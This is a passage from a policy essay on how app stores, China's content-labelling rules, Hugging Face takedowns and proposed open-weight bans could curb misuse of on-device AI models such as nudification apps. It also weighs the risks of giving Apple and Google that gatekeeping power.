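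Google also requires AI apps to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. These reports are a reasonable substitute for a log when a chatbot insults its user. They don't help with a nudification app, because the user wanted the output and the victim has probably never opened the app.

Review becomes harder when an app fetches its model after installation. Suppose a small photo editor downloads 4 GB of weights when someone first opens it. Both stores forbid apps from downloading code that changes what they do, but weights are generally data rather than code, so the download is usually allowed. A reviewer can wait for the download and run the four face swaps, but the developer can put a different model at the same address the next day without changing the app in the store.

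A store could close this gap by making the developer register a hash of each model file. The app would refuse any file that didn't match, and a new model would need a new test. Apple and Google already offer to deliver large files for developers, so they could instead require image models to come through their systems, and could keep a copy of what users receive. In this respect an on-device model is easier to police than a hosted one, because a developer can replace a model on a server without changing anything on the phone.

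Some apps let the user choose the model. PocketPal AI is a free chat app that downloads open-weight models from Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million. An app store reviewer can test the few models that such an app recommends, but not the rest. Banning these apps would also take them away from doctors and lawyers who want a private assistant. For image apps, the store could require a nudity filter on the images they generate, and Apple already supplies one to developers. That filter works only if the user or a parent has switched on a related setting, so Apple would have to change that requirement. The filter also can't tell whether the person shown consented, so it would block some lawful pictures.

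### China's duties on app stores

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, require services to add a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's data. When a developer applies to list an app, the app store must ask whether the app generates content with AI and, if it does, check the developer's documents about its labels.

This part of the duty works wherever the model runs, because the store acts before anyone has used the app. But the store checks only paperwork, and a developer could submit a good description of labels that don't work. If the store also had to generate a few images and look for the labels, the check would take only minutes longer.

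The rules are much less effective against people who run models themselves, because someone who loads open weights into a desktop program isn't offering a service and hasn't used an app store. China also forbids anyone to maliciously remove labels or supply tools for doing so, which covers a person who publishes a program modified to remove them. But to enforce the ban against people who use that program at home, the state still has to find them one at a time.

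### Ways round the stores

A developer who fails review, or a user who can't find a removed app, has other options:

| How the software arrives | Who checks it first | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's or Google's own store | Apple or Google | Content, security and whether the listing is honest |
| Another iPhone store in the EU | Apple, then that store | Apple looks mainly for security problems and fraud, and the store sets its own content rules |
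| Android app from a website | Google, increasingly | The developer's identity, and malware |
| Mac or Windows program | Apple or Microsoft, in part | Mainly malware |
| Web page | Nobody | Browsers warn about some known dangerous sites |

A website is the easiest way around an app's removal, as DeepSeek's Italian users found. Websites can also run AI on the device itself. A standard called WebGPU lets a web page download a small model and run it on the phone's graphics chip, without an app. Computers have never depended on a single store, and most people who run their own models download programs such as LM Studio directly from the maker's site.

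The EU's Digital Markets Act, which is designed to limit the power of the largest technology platforms, has required Apple to allow other companies' app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. Apple still checks every app for security, but it can't apply its full content rules to apps in those stores. In February 2025 one of these stores, AltStore PAL, began offering Hot Tub, a pornography app that Apple would have rejected from its own store. Apple said it was deeply concerned about the risks to users, especially children.

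Unlike pornography apps, nudification apps are illegal. The EU's ban applies to the developer whichever store carries the app, and regulators can also find and question the company behind an alternative store. But each additional store gives regulators another company to watch, and small stores have fewer staff to run tests.

Android has always let people install apps from outside Google's store. In August 2025 Google announced that developers of such apps would have to verify their identity with Google, or most Android phones would block their apps. The requirement was to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026, with other countries to follow from 2027. Google compares it to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. After protests, Google promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps, and developers can still install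 apps from a connected computer.

Developer verification would let the police identify who made a nudification app that spreads through a messaging group, which they often don't know now, but it wouldn't show what the app does. TTP's experience also suggests that a name on file is of little use by itself, since emails to some of the developers listed in the official stores bounced. Verification also wouldn't affect the model weights, because they aren't an app.

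### Removing weights from Hugging Face

Most people who run a model locally get the weights from Hugging Face. The site scans uploads for malicious code. It also bans sexual material involving children and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, but it relies mostly on complaints to find violations. Testing what two million models can produce would take far more work than testing the face-swap apps, though testing the few thousand most downloaded models would cover much of the use.

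Taking a model down doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive forum, but people who already had it shared it elsewhere. In December 2023 Stanford researchers found child abuse material in the image collection from which the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, was drawn. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of the model from Hugging Face without explanation. Other users soon posted the same weights on the same site, which the licence allowed.

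When one site removes models, users can also move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

An automatic search for copies would need to compare more than file hashes, because changing a single weight or storing the weights with fewer bits changes the hash but leaves the model's behavior much the same. A site could compare the weights themselves, since most altered versions stay numerically close to the original. This would catch many re-uploads on a site that wants to find them, but not copies on a site in another country or files that people pass directly to each other.

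Takedowns are still worthwhile for models built for abuse. A file that people can find only by asking in the right forum gets far fewer users than one that appears in a search on a well-known site, and fewer apps and hosting companies will build on it. Removing a general model that already has millions of downloads comes too late to achieve much.

### What a ban on open weights would require

Some proposals would go further and ban certain open weights altogether. In a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit the import of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's weights could be a crime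 under the bill, which hasn't become law.

A ban on publishing future models would be fairly easy to enforce against domestic companies, because the state could act while the developer still held the only copy. The state would have to decide which models the ban covered, presumably by their training compute or test results. But Chinese developers would go on publishing, so people could still download models of the kind that domestic companies couldn't release.

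Stopping those downloads would mean blocking foreign repositories and the many sites that copy them. Qwen3-8B takes up 4.4 GB at 4-bit precision and downloads in about six minutes on an ordinary 100-megabit connection. Anyone who wanted to hide the download could use a VPN. The file also fits on the cheapest memory stick, and even China's national firewall can't block copies shared that way.

A ban on models people already have would need to make possession a crime. Britain has such an offence for AI tools that generate child abuse material, but Qwen3-8B has many lawful uses. The police would have to treat every hospital, student and programmer with a copy as a suspect, and could find the copies only by searching private computers. Since the model is far less capable than frontier models, the ban would make the public very little safer.

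The case for banning a dangerous model is therefore much stronger before its release than at any point afterward. A ban would also need evidence about that model, such as a test in which a copy without safeguards gave real help with a biological weapon. Cutting off everyone's access to ordinary models because some people misuse them would punish legitimate users, such as translators, for the actions of thieves who write fake bank emails.

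### Objections to relying on Apple and Google

Making app stores enforce safety rules gives more power to two companies that already control almost every phone. Apple and Google decided whether DeepSeek's app stayed available in Germany, and neither had to persuade a judge. People can object to that whether or not they think Kamp was right. Christakis would have regulators rely on the GDPR's own enforcement powers by default. As a last resort, against firms that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate, he would have them use a binding order under Article 9 of the DSA, which can be appealed. Such an order is a better procedure than a notice, but the DSA only sets out its form, so a regulator still needs another law that lets it issue one.

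Governments can also pressure stores to remove apps for reasons unrelated to safety. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it. Apple said the app could put officers at risk, and its developer said it was protected speech. For years, China has had Apple remove news and messaging apps. A store that routinely removes AI apps on request could also remove an app because it runs politically unwelcome models.

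The best protection is to limit the stores' duty to things that anyone can check. Anyone who tests whether an app will put a stranger's face on a nude body will get the same answer, and a developer who disagrees can repeat the test in front of a judge. Whether a chatbot is "harmful" depends on who is judging it. In the EU, the DSA already requires stores to give developers reasons for a removal and a way to complain.

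Apple and Google supply their own on-device models and could use safety as an excuse to keep out rivals. The Digital Markets Act lets Apple protect the security of its phones only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. A legal test for nude face swaps that applied equally to every store and to Apple's and Google's own apps would be easier to defend than a general right to reject whatever Apple considers unsafe. It would also save small developers from guessing what a reviewer wants. An independent laboratory could run the test so that no company had to submit its model to a competitor.

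Campaigners have the opposite complaint, that Apple and Google have too little reason to enforce their rules because they share in the revenue. The two companies take up to 30 per cent of payments in apps, so their share of the $122 million that TTP counted was at most about $37 million over the apps' lifetimes. That is a trivial sum for either company, and neglect seems a likelier explanation than greed. Sherman cites a later TTP estimate of $3.9 billion for the companies' combined revenue, but she includes Grok. TTP had left Grok out of its April count because Grok refused the test requests, and people mostly use it for other things. Whichever figure is used, a fine for each app that fails a published test would give the stores a reason to run the test before the public does.
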